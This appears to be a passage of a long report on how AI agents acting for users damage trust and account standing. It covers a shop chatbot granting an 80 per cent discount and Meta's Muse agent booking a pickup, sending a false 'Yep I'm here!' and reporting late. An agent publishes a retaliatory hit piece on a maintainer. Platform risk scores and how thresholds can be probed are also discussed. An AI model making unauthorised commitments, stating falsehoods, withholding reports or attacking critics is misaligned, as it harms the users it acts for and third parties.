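The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Искусственная помощь* (2026) describes a British shop owner who had a chatbot answer customers' questions between six in the evening and nine in the morning. It caused no trouble for six months. In early February 2026 a customer spent the night asking it for a discount. The chatbot agreed to 25 per cent and, an hour later, to 80 per cent. The customer ordered £8,000 worth of goods, paid a fifth of the price and attached a screenshot of the conversation. The owner cancelled the order and returned the money when he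 woke up, and the customer threatened to sue.

Vedomosti names neither man, so the story is hard to check, and a shop's chatbot is simpler than an agent with access to someone's mailbox. But the designer would face the same choice about whether to keep the promise. The owner broke it and lost one customer rather than give up £6,400 of the listed price. That was perhaps a small loss, since the customer had spent an evening haggling with a chatbot. Losing a regular client who had asked for nothing and believed the offer would be more serious.

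The best-documented case of an agent committing its user to something is also a sale, and it is much smaller. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new agent Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. One listing was a Logitech keyboard for CA$15. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from the screenshots he posted:

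1. Muse agreed a sale with a buyer named Usman and gave him Robb's address for the pickup. Usman said he would come between 8 and 10 pm.
2. He reached the building at about 9:15 pm, waited and sent several messages.
3. At 9:27 pm an automatic reply from Robb's account told him "Yep I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit.
4. Usman left at 9:38 pm, upset, and gave Robb a negative rating.
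5. Muse sent him an apology from Robb's account.

Muse did not tell Robb what had happened until after the apology, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. Robb told it never to do that again and to check with him before agreeing to any pickup.

The false statement was probably more damaging than the unauthorised promise. Forgetting an appointment makes a seller look unreliable, but writing that he is there while the buyer stands outside a locked door makes him seem to be playing with the buyer. Robb thought the reply was "almost like teasing the guy". He immediately lost some of Usman's goodwill, and the rating gave other buyers a reason to distrust him too.

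It is less clear whether Muse exceeded its permissions. When the story broke, Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the screenshots could not settle the question. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said that in similar reports the company had consistently found Muse following instructions and asking for permission correctly. Robb then went through the records with Meta and acknowledged that he had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked to send Marketplace messages. That permission covered a reply template containing the pickup address he had entered. He had assumed that Muse would still ask before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit.

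Singleton said Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Robb's own correction makes that fairly believable about the address. But the statement concerns privacy and doesn't establish that permission to send messages included permission to accept a low price. On another of Robb's listings, Muse seemingly suggested that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error to the Associated Press, whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

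So Muse made at least one mistake regardless of its settings, and it probably had technical permission to send the address. Whether it had permission to close the keyboard sale is unclear. By Robb's account, the pickup was what Wang and colleagues call a boundary violation, even if the settings allowed every message. Robb says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer, which suggests that the company also understands how he misread it.

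### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The agents run by Luo, Boyd and Robb used their owners' names or accounts. The agent that published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer, one of Wang and colleagues' incidents mentioned earlier, had its own accounts, and the people it annoyed could not tell who was running it.

An AI agent targeted Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. The library has about 130 million downloads a month, according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his blog, The Shamblog. In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Shambaugh closed the proposal under a policy that requires contributions to come from humans. The agent, which also went by MJ Rathbun, told him to "Judge the code, not the coder"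 and linked to a blog post about his "gatekeeping behavior."

Shambaugh later reconstructed the account's activity and found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, publishing the 1,100-word post eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The pattern does make it unlikely that a person was typing throughout, but somebody could have instructed the agent in advance to retaliate against anyone who obstructed it, as Shambaugh acknowledges on The Shamblog.

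The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He apologised and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared. This account rests on his word alone, and he had an obvious interest in being believed.

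Shambaugh spent hours that same day writing a reply, which he thought had worked "for now". He was unusually well prepared, since he already knew how such agents behaved and had removed his personal details from data brokers' files. Then a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica used AI to write about the affair and published invented quotations attributed to him. According to a magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body, he told his story "at tremendous cost to his privacy".

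Shambaugh contrasts the operator of MJ Rathbun with Ars Technica. The site admitted the fabrication, its reporter apologised by name, and readers who knew whom to be angry with left more than 1,300 comments under the statement. Nobody could put the same pressure on MJ Rathbun's operator. Shambaugh concludes that reputation cannot keep an agent in check if nobody can trace it to its operator.

That seems largely right, though an anonymous operator may still lose something. His reputation is intact for now, but many people think badly of whoever ran MJ Rathbun, and they will think badly of him if his identity comes out. He also can't claim credit for the experiment, and friends who know what he did may trust him less. Only the agent's accounts were at risk, and the agent was still proposing code changes to other projects after the incident. He could abandon those accounts and start again, like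 the operators in *Tempting the Agent*.

The designer has no such protection. If her agent had published the same post from her portfolio site, matplotlib's users would have known to blame her before she woke up, and her clients could have found the post by searching for her name.

### What happened to the relationships afterwards

Of these cases, only Robb's has much reporting on the relationship afterwards. According to SMARTmania, he and Usman cleared up the misunderstanding, and Usman later bought something else from him. This is encouraging, but Robb had an audience and a company eager to help him work out what had gone wrong, and the two men were strangers with CA$15 at stake. It is unclear from the coverage whether Usman changed his rating.

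None of the cases here documents a lasting change in a relationship. Nobody seems to have asked Boyd's contacts what they thought of him a month later. Vembu did not say in his posts whether he would still deal with the founder. The British customer was angry when Vedomosti wrote about him, but that does not show whether he ever shopped there again. Well-documented cases from 2026 in which a client, friend or supplier broke with someone over an agent's message are very hard to find.

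This is poor evidence that such losses are rare. The people in these stories mostly had a reason to publish: Robb reviews gadgets, Shambaugh wanted rules for agents, and Boyd had a warning about software he considered dangerous. A freelancer who has lost a client through an embarrassing email has good reason to keep quiet, and the client may never have told her why he left. Measuring the damage would require following contacts who received a bad message from an agent, and similar contacts who didn't, for long enough to see who stopped replying.

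## Trust lost when people learn that an AI wrote the message

People can lose goodwill over a message even when nothing in it is wrong. Suppose the father of the man who prints the designer's work dies. Her agent sees the news in her inbox and sends him a short, kind note of condolence, which touches him. When he thanks her for it a month later, she has no idea what he is talking about. He now thinks less of the note, and probably less of her.

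One reason is that the printer took the note as evidence of effort and attention. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) explains this with signalling theory, which holds that a signal is more credible the more the sender gives up to send it. For example, a handwritten apology is better evidence of remorse than a text message. The printer already knew that his father had died, so he learned little from the note except that the designer had stopped work to think about him. Once he learns that a program produced it in seconds, he can no longer conclude that from the note.

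He may also feel deceived about who he was dealing with. Perhaps he wrote back about his father's last weeks, which he would never have described to software. Finding out would hurt even if the designer had spent an afternoon teaching the agent to write good condolences.

Deception and missing effort probably both matter. The experiments suggest that telling people an AI wrote a message still lowers trust, which deception alone would not explain, and that being found out lowers it more, which missing effort alone would not explain. The designer would therefore probably lose some of the printer's trust by adding a line saying that an AI wrote the note, but she would probably lose more if he found out later.

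Early research was mostly about suspicion. *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) describes a 2019 study in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people a mixture of human and AI-generated Airbnb profiles. People trusted profiles less when they suspected an AI had written them. In 2023 Hohenstein and colleagues studied "smart replies", the ready-made answers that messaging software suggests. According to the survey *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), these replies made communication more efficient and its language more positive, but people trusted their partners less if they suspected them of using AI. Later researchers told people that AI was involved. Some also tested whether people suspect AI use when nobody tells them, and found that they mostly don't.

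### How much trust people withdraw

In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants, who consistently trusted people less when those people admitted using AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives examples in which trust fell by 16 to 20 per cent. The tasks ranged from communications to analysis and art, and those who disclosed AI use included supervisors, professors and creatives. OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of the journal that published the experiments, adds that the effect held across different wordings and whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Careful phrasing therefore probably can't prevent the loss of trust.

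Schilke and Reimann found that people had less trust in a person who disclosed using AI than in an AI that did the same task by itself, according to Glessmer's (2025) reading notes. Sahebi and colleagues report their explanation that nobody can tell which parts of the work the person did or who is responsible for the result.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to see them as less competent and motivated if they used AI at work, and people did judge AI users this way. An earlier poster by the same researchers, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, reports that people considered AI users lazier than employees who got other help or none. In a hiring task that rewarded participants for choosing well, those who didn't use AI hired AI users less often. Help from a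 colleague also saves effort, so people seem to infer more laziness from AI use than the saved time alone would justify.

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman's 2025 study is closer to the designer's emails. They showed 1,100 professionals congratulatory messages that, according to Asianet Newsable, ranged from lightly edited for grammar to largely written by AI. Participants found AI-assisted writing professional but had doubts about managers who used a medium or high amount of help. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* quotes Coman on the "tension between perceptions of message quality and perceptions of the sender".

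That distinction helps explain an earlier, more positive result from the same two researchers. Coman and Cardon's *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, a study of 887 working adults, found that people generally liked AI-generated messages whether or not they knew the source. But as Sahebi and colleagues point out, messages with a disclosure scored lower for sincerity and caring, so a client can like the designer's email and still think less of her for not writing it.

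The sender will probably underestimate how much the recipient minds. In the 2025 study, people rated their own use of AI about the same however much it had helped them, but the amount of help affected how they rated other people's use, according to Coman, quoted by CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

### Messages that nobody edited

Most of these people at least worked with the AI before they sent anything. An agent with permission to send may write to a client without its user seeing the text. Readers notice such neglect. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports 103 comments about a lack of human effort and agency. The comments became harsher as the AI's disclosed share of the text rose. One reader, told that AI had written 70 per cent of a text, complained of "barely any effort to proofread what the AI wrote".

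Zhu and Molnar tested the extreme case by asking 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a close friend, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter or feedback on a marketing project. Within each scenario, the researchers varied only the information about the email's origin. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including friendliness, sincerity and diligence. The researchers combined these ratings into a score on which zero is roughly the average and one unit is roughly the usual spread between participants.

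| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its origin | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it word by word | 0.39 |
| It could be either human or AI | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

The gap between an email that Alex wrote and one that AI wrote was 1.69 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.8 that psychologists usually call a large effect. The study's design may explain some of the gap, because participants read a description of AI chatbots and then learned, immediately after reading a warm email, that Alex hadn't altered a word. A real client is more likely to get a vague hint weeks later.

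Sahebi and colleagues had 547 participants read a work email or social media post from someone called JT, in favour of remote work. Participants then learned that JT had written it alone, had used AI to refine his thoughts, or had left it to an AI tool that wrote it "without any assistance or oversight by JT". They found communication involving AI less trustworthy and less authentic, and were less willing to rely on its content. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't say afterwards who had written the text, so the result applies only to people who had noticed who wrote it.

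Even these experiments differ from the case of an agent that decides by itself to write to the printer. Alex presumably wanted to thank his friend and asked a chatbot for the words, whereas the designer didn't know there was any reason to send condolences. The printer might judge her more harshly for that, or less harshly because she never tried to pass the note off as her own, and neither experiment can show which.

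### What people do when trust costs money

Nearly all this evidence comes from vignettes, short invented situations in which people say how they would react. People who say they would trust a sender less might still do business with him. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do by having 1,637 participants play trust games for real money. One player wrote a message asking a second player for trust, in some cases with an AI tool that suggested how to continue the text. The second player then chose how many points to send. The points were tripled, and the first player decided how many to return.

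In the first experiment, AI assistance made no reliable difference to the points sent or to stated trust, even when the recipient knew about it. In the second, AI-assisted messages earned slightly fewer points, but AI use explained only about 1 per cent of the variation, and disclosing it didn't widen the gap. Writers with AI also finished sooner, so they gained more trust per minute of writing.

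This is good evidence against a general rule that AI-written messages destroy trust. But the players were strangers who dealt with each other only once, and the writer always had the final say over the message. A player mainly wants to know whether he will get his money back, and he can learn little about that from the effort behind a message. The result probably applies better to the designer's first reply to a poster buyer than to her note to the printer. Recipients in the second experiment also sent fewer points when AI had written more of the message. The researchers urge caution about this finding because most writers used AI for either almost none of the text or nearly all of it.

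People can even take AI use as a sign of effort. Most interviewees in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) thought that somebody who asked AI how to talk to them was working on the relationship. One almost cried when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to get closer to her. All the interviewees had used AI for such advice themselves, so they may have been lenient. But their view fits the effort mechanism quite well, because the mother had spent time thinking about her daughter, which she wouldn't have needed to do if an agent had written unprompted.

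### Whether to tell the recipient

A designer who considered only first impressions would not disclose that an AI wrote the message. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, people who knew nothing about the email's origin rated its sender, Alex, about as highly as people who knew that he had written it. They weren't suspicious, though 46 per cent of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message to somebody in the previous two weeks. Even when the researchers raised the possibility that Alex had used AI, participants put the chance at only about 19 per cent, judging by their ratings.

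Undisclosed AI help can improve a writer's image. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had British adults write paragraphs on political questions and then edit AI versions as needed to reflect their opinions. Readers who didn't know which versions involved AI found the writers of the AI versions more confident, better informed (by 23.4 points out of 100) and friendlier (by 4.5 points). The writers had edited the AI text only 23 per cent of the time, so a person who reviews her agent's drafts may often send them unchanged.

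Some people already take care to hide that an AI wrote their messages. The students in *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) checked that AI-written messages didn't look AI-written and that they sounded like the students themselves.

The argument for disclosing AI use depends on how people react if they find out later. Schilke and Reimann write, in an article published by the University of Arizona, that their findings suggest exposure erodes trust even more than disclosure. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 1,500 people and public health messages. Disclosing AI at the start made the message less credible, and readers retained 17 per cent less of it, but the institution kept its credibility. When readers learned about the AI afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. The size of the effect may be different for a poster designer,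 who doesn't have a health agency's duty to the public.

If being found out loses the designer twice as much goodwill as admitting she used AI, staying silent loses less on average when the client has a less than 50 per cent chance of finding out. That is very likely the case for a single email, but an agent sends many. If each message carried an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing the AI, the chance of discovery would reach about 50 per cent by the thirty-fifth. Once she found out, the client would also wonder about the earlier messages, including the ones the designer wrote herself. The designer can also reveal the agent's involvement by looking confused when somebody thanks her for a message she didn't know it had sent.

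This calculation includes only her goodwill and leaves out the client's interest in knowing who he is talking to. Participants in Sahebi and colleagues' study thought it was important to disclose AI use, but then penalised messages that disclosed it. This penalty is unfair to honest senders and gives everyone else a reason to hide their AI use.

### Delivery times and condolences

The choice to use an agent matters much less when the message tells a poster buyer that his order will arrive on Thursday. He wants the date and doesn't care how much effort went into the message. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, which found far less criticism of people who used AI for practical jobs such as organising schedules than of people who used it for social tasks. Everett explains that when someone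 uses AI for a social task, observers see a lack of effort and also conclude that the person cares less about what the task represents.

*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who write with AI made a similar distinction. They considered it acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people they were close to. According to SciTechDaily, Cardon and Coman advise managers to use AI for meeting reminders and factual announcements, but as little as possible for praise, congratulations or personal feedback. Because their participants read congratulations, the Kent research better supports the advice about reminders.

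Apologies, like condolences, can lose people's trust when they learn that an AI wrote them. This matters when an agent apologises for its own mistake, as Muse did from Robb's account. Zhu and Molnar describe a 2023 study by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less likely to forgive the sender, when the sender had used AI to write it. The harm was smaller if the sender had used AI only to translate the apology or correct its grammar.

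People might react just as badly to a human ghostwriter. In *The illusion of empathy*, people rated how authentic an emotional message seemed before and after learning its source. The average rating fell from 3.78 to 2.08 when the source was an AI and from 3.80 to 2.15 when it was an unknown person, but rose from 3.83 to 4.35 when it was a friend. The groups had only about 40 people each, but the pattern suggests that people mainly want a personal message to come from someone close to them. If so, the printer would be nearly as disappointed to learn that the designer had paid an assistant to write the note.

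### Whether the penalty will fade

People may stop minding as AI-written messages become normal. A vignette experiment in Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) gives some grounds for expecting this. Disclosure first made a person's way of working seem less typical, which lowered people's view of the person's commitment and authenticity, and with it their trust. If using AI becomes typical, that first effect should weaken. *Inspired or entitled?* similarly argues that once everybody in a workplace uses AI, observers learn little about a colleague from knowing that he uses it.

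Familiarity with AI hasn't removed the loss of trust so far. According to the University of Arizona's account, frequent AI users also trusted people less for disclosing AI use, and nearly half of Zhu and Molnar's participants had recently done what they condemned in Alex. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the effect will last. None of these experiments followed the same two people over time, so they can't show whether a client's annoyance would last for months or whether ten years of good dealings would reduce it.

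The part of the penalty that comes from AI being unusual will probably fade first. The part that comes from effort may not fade, because a condolence note that took no effort is poor evidence of sympathy however many people send one. The gap could also close because notes the designer writes herself start to make a worse impression. Zhu and Molnar treat the impression of a recipient who is unsure whether the sender used AI as an average of how he would judge a human writer and an AI user, weighted by how likely he thinks each is. If the printer came to think the two equally likely, and still minded AI use as much as their participants did, a note that the designer had written herself would score about −0.28 on their scale instead of 0.39.

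## How platforms add up hidden signals and act at a threshold

A client judges the designer by a handful of messages, and if he becomes unfriendly she can call him and ask why. The marketplace where she sells her posters has too many sellers for its staff to assess each one, so it leaves most of that work to software. The software records each account's activity, combines the records into an estimate of risk, and restricts or closes the account when the estimate gets too high. Her agent's actions go into the same record as her own.

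### From a signal to a sanction

Enforcement of this kind has four steps:

1. The platform collects *signals*, observations that are more common among abusive accounts than among honest ones.
2. It combines them into a running score or a count of violations.
3. It compares the total with an *enforcement threshold*, the level at which it restricts or closes an account.
4. It imposes a sanction, such as a slower sending rate, a block lasting some hours or a permanent ban.

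A *hidden score* is a running estimate of this sort that the account holder cannot see.

Typical signals are complaints, speed, repeated text and unusual logins, and an agent can produce all of them while doing honest work. It can answer forty buyers in the time the designer needs for one, often in nearly the same words. If it runs on its maker's computers, the marketplace may see her account in use from a distant data centre an hour after she signed in at home. A few irritated buyers may report her. Honest sellers also paste stock answers and travel, so a single signal proves very little, and a sensible platform waits for several before acting.

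Google's reCAPTCHA, which websites use to tell people from bots, turns a visitor's behaviour into a score. According to Google's *reCAPTCHA v3*, the service scores each request "without user friction", so the visitor solves no puzzle and may not notice the test. The score runs from 0.0 for high risk to 1.0 for a visit that is very likely legitimate. Google sends it to the website, which chooses its own threshold, so two websites can treat the same visit differently. SecurityWeek gave the recommended default as 0.5 when the service launched. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* suggests first running the service without acting on the scores, then setting thresholds based on the traffic.

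Some scores come with a reason code. One code means that the behaviour matches an automated agent, another that traffic is higher than normal, and a third that the pattern of use differs from what was expected. The designer's agent could trigger the first code just by returning her faulty printer as she asked.

reCAPTCHA scores one interaction at a time, so it supplies a signal rather than an account's running total. Google Cloud also advises site owners to act "in the background instead of blocking traffic", for example by limiting a suspicious user's unanswered friend requests or putting real sales ahead of bots. A shop that followed this advice could move the designer's order down the queue, and neither she nor her agent would get an error message.

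### Complaint rates for email

Email providers publish more of their thresholds than most platforms do. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require everyone who writes to personal Gmail accounts to keep their spam rate below 0.3 per cent, and advise keeping it below 0.1 per cent. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* defines the spam rate as the share of messages delivered to engaged recipients' inboxes that those recipients then mark as spam.

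Suppose the designer has her own web domain and sends a newsletter to 1,000 past buyers, all of whom use Gmail. One of them marks it as spam, so her spam rate is 0.1 per cent. Her agent then sends a follow-up to 200 of them, and three mark that as spam too. She now has four complaints in 1,200 messages, or 0.33 per cent, which is over the limit.

Google calculates the rate daily, so that sum assumes everything went out on the same day. If the agent had waited until the next morning, that day's rate would have been 3 in 200, or 1.5 per cent. With so few messages, one annoyed reader can change the rate a lot.

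The harm starts below a spam rate of 0.3 per cent, and crossing that level does not by itself close an account. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, rates above 0.1 per cent make a bulk sender's messages less likely to reach the inbox, and the effect gets worse from 0.3 per cent. A bulk sender is anyone who has ever sent about 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, and the label is permanent. Above 0.3 per cent, a bulk sender also loses access to mitigation, Google's help with delivery problems, until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row.

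The designer, with 1,200 messages, is not a bulk sender. The 0.3 per cent limit still applies to her, but the penalties in the FAQ mostly concern larger senders, and the consequences for her are less clearly defined. If people often report messages from her domain as spam, Gmail becomes more likely to treat later ones as spam, and Google warns that high spam rates harm the delivery of every type of message from a sender. An invoice could end up in the spam folder of a client who never received the newsletter.

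She can look up her spam rate in Postmaster Tools, Google's free service for people who send email from their own domains. But Google may leave out data for days when she sends little, to protect the privacy of recipients. The rate can also mislead her, because it is based only on messages that reached an inbox. Once Gmail is filtering most of her mail into spam folders, hardly anyone is left to complain, and the rate may drop to zero even though her standing with Gmail is poor.

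An ordinary gmail.com address has a different published limit. According to Google's *Limits for sending and receiving emails*, someone who sends more than 500 emails in a day gets an error and should be able to send again within 1 to 24 hours. Google runs a similar system for Workspace, its paid version for organisations. An agent can learn from a limit like this because the error appears at once, shows what the problem is and goes away within a day.

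Gmail seems to have a second, unpublished limit below the first one of 500 messages. *On Gmail daily sending limit* (2024), an unofficial blog, reports that people in Gmail's help community often complain of messages bouncing after about 100. It suggests that Google withholds the details mostly to prevent abuse, and adds that this makes it hard for genuine users to work out what went wrong.

A sudden increase in sending volume can also count against a sender. Google warns people without a history of large mailings that doubling their volume at once may slow their sending or lower their reputation. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* advises senders whom Gmail has already slowed down to stop for 15 minutes, try a single message, and stay below their earlier volume for 24 hours. A program that immediately resends every bounced message goes against this advice.

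### Violations that the account holder can count

YouTube counts violations instead of keeping a hidden score, and it tells users about each one. The first violation of its Community Guidelines typically brings only a warning, which expires after 90 days if the user takes a short training course. The next brings a strike and a week without uploads. A second strike within 90 days means two weeks without posting, and a third may mean permanent removal. Each time, YouTube emails the user saying what it removed, which policy the content violated, how this affects the channel and what the user can do next.

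If the designer's agent uploaded a video that broke a rule, she would therefore hear about it while she still had a channel. YouTube reported in its 2019 post *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* that 94 per cent of people who got a first strike never got a second, and took this as proof that the system worked. Some of them would have followed the rules anyway, and others may have stopped posting, so the strikes probably explain only part of that figure. Still, after an unexplained penalty they would have known much less about what to correct.

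Even when a platform shows users how many violations they have, it may act without warning. YouTube can remove a channel after a single case of severe abuse, and it reserves the right to restrict creators at its discretion. According to LinkedIn's *California Terms of Service Report*, LinkedIn generally tells a member when it removes her content and which policy the content broke, and repeated violations can lead to a restricted account. A member who gets such a notice knows she is closer to a restriction, but not how many violations would lead to one.

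### Why platforms keep their scores secret

Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said platforms believe that openness helps "bad actors" manipulate their systems. By that reasoning, if a marketplace announced that it closed accounts at forty automated messages an hour, a spammer would send thirty-nine from each of a thousand accounts.

Some platforms also hide the sanction. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) describes shadowbanning, in which a platform secretly silences a user, and explains that owners use it when they expect people to evade an open ban. A spammer who doesn't know he is banned may keep writing posts that nobody sees instead of opening a new account.

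This defence of secrecy is reasonable, but secrecy protects less than it seems to. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) cites a warning by Hardt and colleagues that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out the rule from its results. The paper adds that people who don't know the rule try to learn it and then game what they have learned.

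The spammer is much better placed than the designer to find the threshold by testing. He can run a hundred accounts at different speeds and see which survive, while she has one account with five years of reviews and can't risk losing it in an experiment. Keeping the threshold secret is meant to stop spammers, and it does make their work harder, which also helps the designer because she competes with fake sellers. But it leaves her knowing less about the threshold than the spammer does.

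Honest users also have to guess what the rules mean and what triggered a penalty. One participant in *Content Moderation Futures* complained that community rules are so vague that users interpret them differently, and according to the study, people may not even realise that moderation has occurred. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a programmer says he lost access to Google's coding tools although he used no scripts or third-party software. He suspects that the system mistook his many parallel chats for a bot. He may be right, but if he is wrong, he could stop using parallel chats and still repeat whatever got him suspended.

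A platform could tell account holders how close they are to a restriction without publishing the formula. The designer would then know when to slow down, but a spammer could also use the warnings to find the threshold. How much that matters probably depends on how easily the spammer can open new accounts.

### A model of a hidden score

A small invented model shows why an agent can do well for days and then lose the account without warning. No platform is known to use these numbers. Each day the marketplace takes nine tenths of the account's score from the day before and adds 0.2 for every automated action:

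*today's score = 0.9 × yesterday's score + 0.2 × today's automated actions*

The score starts at zero, and the marketplace bans the account when it reaches 10. The agent might take four or seven actions a day.

| End of day | Score at four actions a day | Score at seven actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 3.79 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 6.56 |
| 9 | 4.90 | 8.58 |
| 11 | 5.49 | 9.61 |
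| 12 | 5.74 | 10.05 (ban) |

At four actions a day, the score levels off at 8, where it loses 0.8 overnight and gains 0.8 the next day, so the marketplace never punishes the account. At seven a day, the score would level off at 14, but it passes 10 on day 12. At five a day, the score gets ever closer to 10 without reaching it, so the account is safe indefinitely, while at six a day it passes 10 on day 18 and the marketplace closes the account.

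The agent gets no sign of this, because every action succeeds under either policy until day 12. By the end of day 11, the faster policy has completed 77 actions and the slower one 44, so an agent that learned from its results would conclude that seven a day was better. The slower policy only catches up on day 21, when it too has completed 84.

The ban resulted from the rate of the actions, not from any single one. The eighty-fourth pushed the score over 10, but it was just like the other 83. If the agent had skipped any one of the 84, even on the first day, the score on day 12 would have stayed slightly below 10 and the ban would have come on day 13. Someone who checked the actions one at a time could reasonably have approved them all.

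Trial and error works when failures are frequent, minor and informative. In the model, the designer loses her account at the first failure and can't tell whether the marketplace objected to the speed, the wording or the place of login. The company that makes the agent could learn more, because it could compare thousands of customers and see which habits preceded a ban. Later customers would benefit from what the company learned from earlier bans, at least until the marketplace moved its threshold.

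The problem gets worse when several agents share an account. Suppose one answers the designer's buyers, another adjusts her prices and a third renews her listings, and each takes two actions a day. Any one of them alone would bring the score to 4 at most. Together they take six actions a day and lose her the account on day 18, though each agent's log contains only two harmless actions a day. Businesses that send email from a shared IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet, face this problem in practice. Google warns that each sender's activity affects the reputation of all the others, and that when the address reaches its sending quota, every domain using it has to stop sending.

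The designer's past use of automation also matters. If she had used a bulk-listing tool before Christmas and her score stood at 6 when the agent started, seven actions a day would get her banned on day 7 instead of day 12. A week without automated actions before the agent started would have brought the score below 3, but she had no way to know she needed to wait. History seems to matter in a similar way for email, where, according to Google, a sender who keeps her spam rate low can better withstand an occasional burst of complaints. The maker of an agent therefore can't name one speed that is safe for every customer.

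Real systems are surely more complicated. They can weigh a complaint more heavily than a fast reply, allow for a long and honest history, or react at once to something serious. They can also send warnings, which would change the result a lot. If the marketplace emailed the designer when her score reached 9, she would get the email on day 10, with two days left to slow down. At four actions a day, she would never get it. But her agent tidies her mailbox and might archive the warning before she saw it.

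### The Belo case

On 17 April 2026, Patricio Molina, an executive at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, complained on X that Anthropic had shut down more than 60 of the company's accounts. Anthropic makes Claude, the AI assistant that Belo's staff used in their daily work. The staff lost access to their past conversations and to the connections they had set up between Claude and other software.

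NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the notice Molina received. Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated its usage policy, and that its team had reviewed them. Anthropic didn't name a rule or an incident, but it offered an appeal form. Molina said the company had no idea which policy it had breached.

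Anthropic restored access after 15 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) describes it as unclear whether Anthropic acted on its own initiative or because of the bad publicity. Molina wrote that the ban was "apparently" a false positive, but neither outlet quotes Anthropic confirming this.

The Belo case is an example of unexplained enforcement. Nothing in these reports suggests that an AI agent misbehaved, so the case should not be counted among the losses that agents have caused. The words "high volume" could equally describe a running total that crossed a threshold or a burst of activity on one day.

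If Molina is right about the false positive, the software and the people who checked it made the same mistake, so human review does not always catch one. It may also be that one employee did break a rule, in which case all his colleagues lost their accounts with him. Belo didn't know whether to discipline somebody, change how it used Claude or do nothing. The general reasons in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, such as repeated policy violations or an account opened from an unsupported country, would not have been enough for it to decide.

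Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the second half of 2025. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the same period and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 0.4 per cent of the number of accounts it banned. This is not the rate of mistakes, because many of the banned accounts were probably disposable ones whose owners never bothered to appeal. Others may have belonged to people like Molina, who had a form to fill in and no idea what they were supposed to have done.

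## Bans and blocks caused by shopping and browsing agents

Spam limits and risk scores apply to everybody on a platform, and an agent mostly triggers them when it works too fast or looks like a thief. Since 2025, several large sites have also written rules specifically for agents. Under some of these rules, the designer can be in breach even if her agent only orders one box of paper at the right price.

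What she loses depends on how the site responds:

| Response | What she can still do | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks the agent | Everything, by hand | The time the agent would have saved |
| It limits a function | Sign in and use the rest | For example, messages to buyers or a place in search results |
| It suspends the account | Wait or appeal | Sales and contact with customers in the meantime |
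| It closes the account | Go to a competitor | Her reviews, order history and contacts on that site |
| It extends the penalty to linked services | Use whatever doesn't depend on the account | Possibly her email, her files and her sign-in to other sites |

Blocking the agent does little to her account standing, though the site may count the attempt towards a hidden score. The other responses damage her standing directly, and how much that matters depends on the account. She can buy ink elsewhere the same afternoon if the retailer closes her account, but she loses five years of reviews if the marketplace does. A penalty that extended to her email account would probably be worse than either, because clients could no longer write to her and she would struggle to tell them why.

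### The rules on agents

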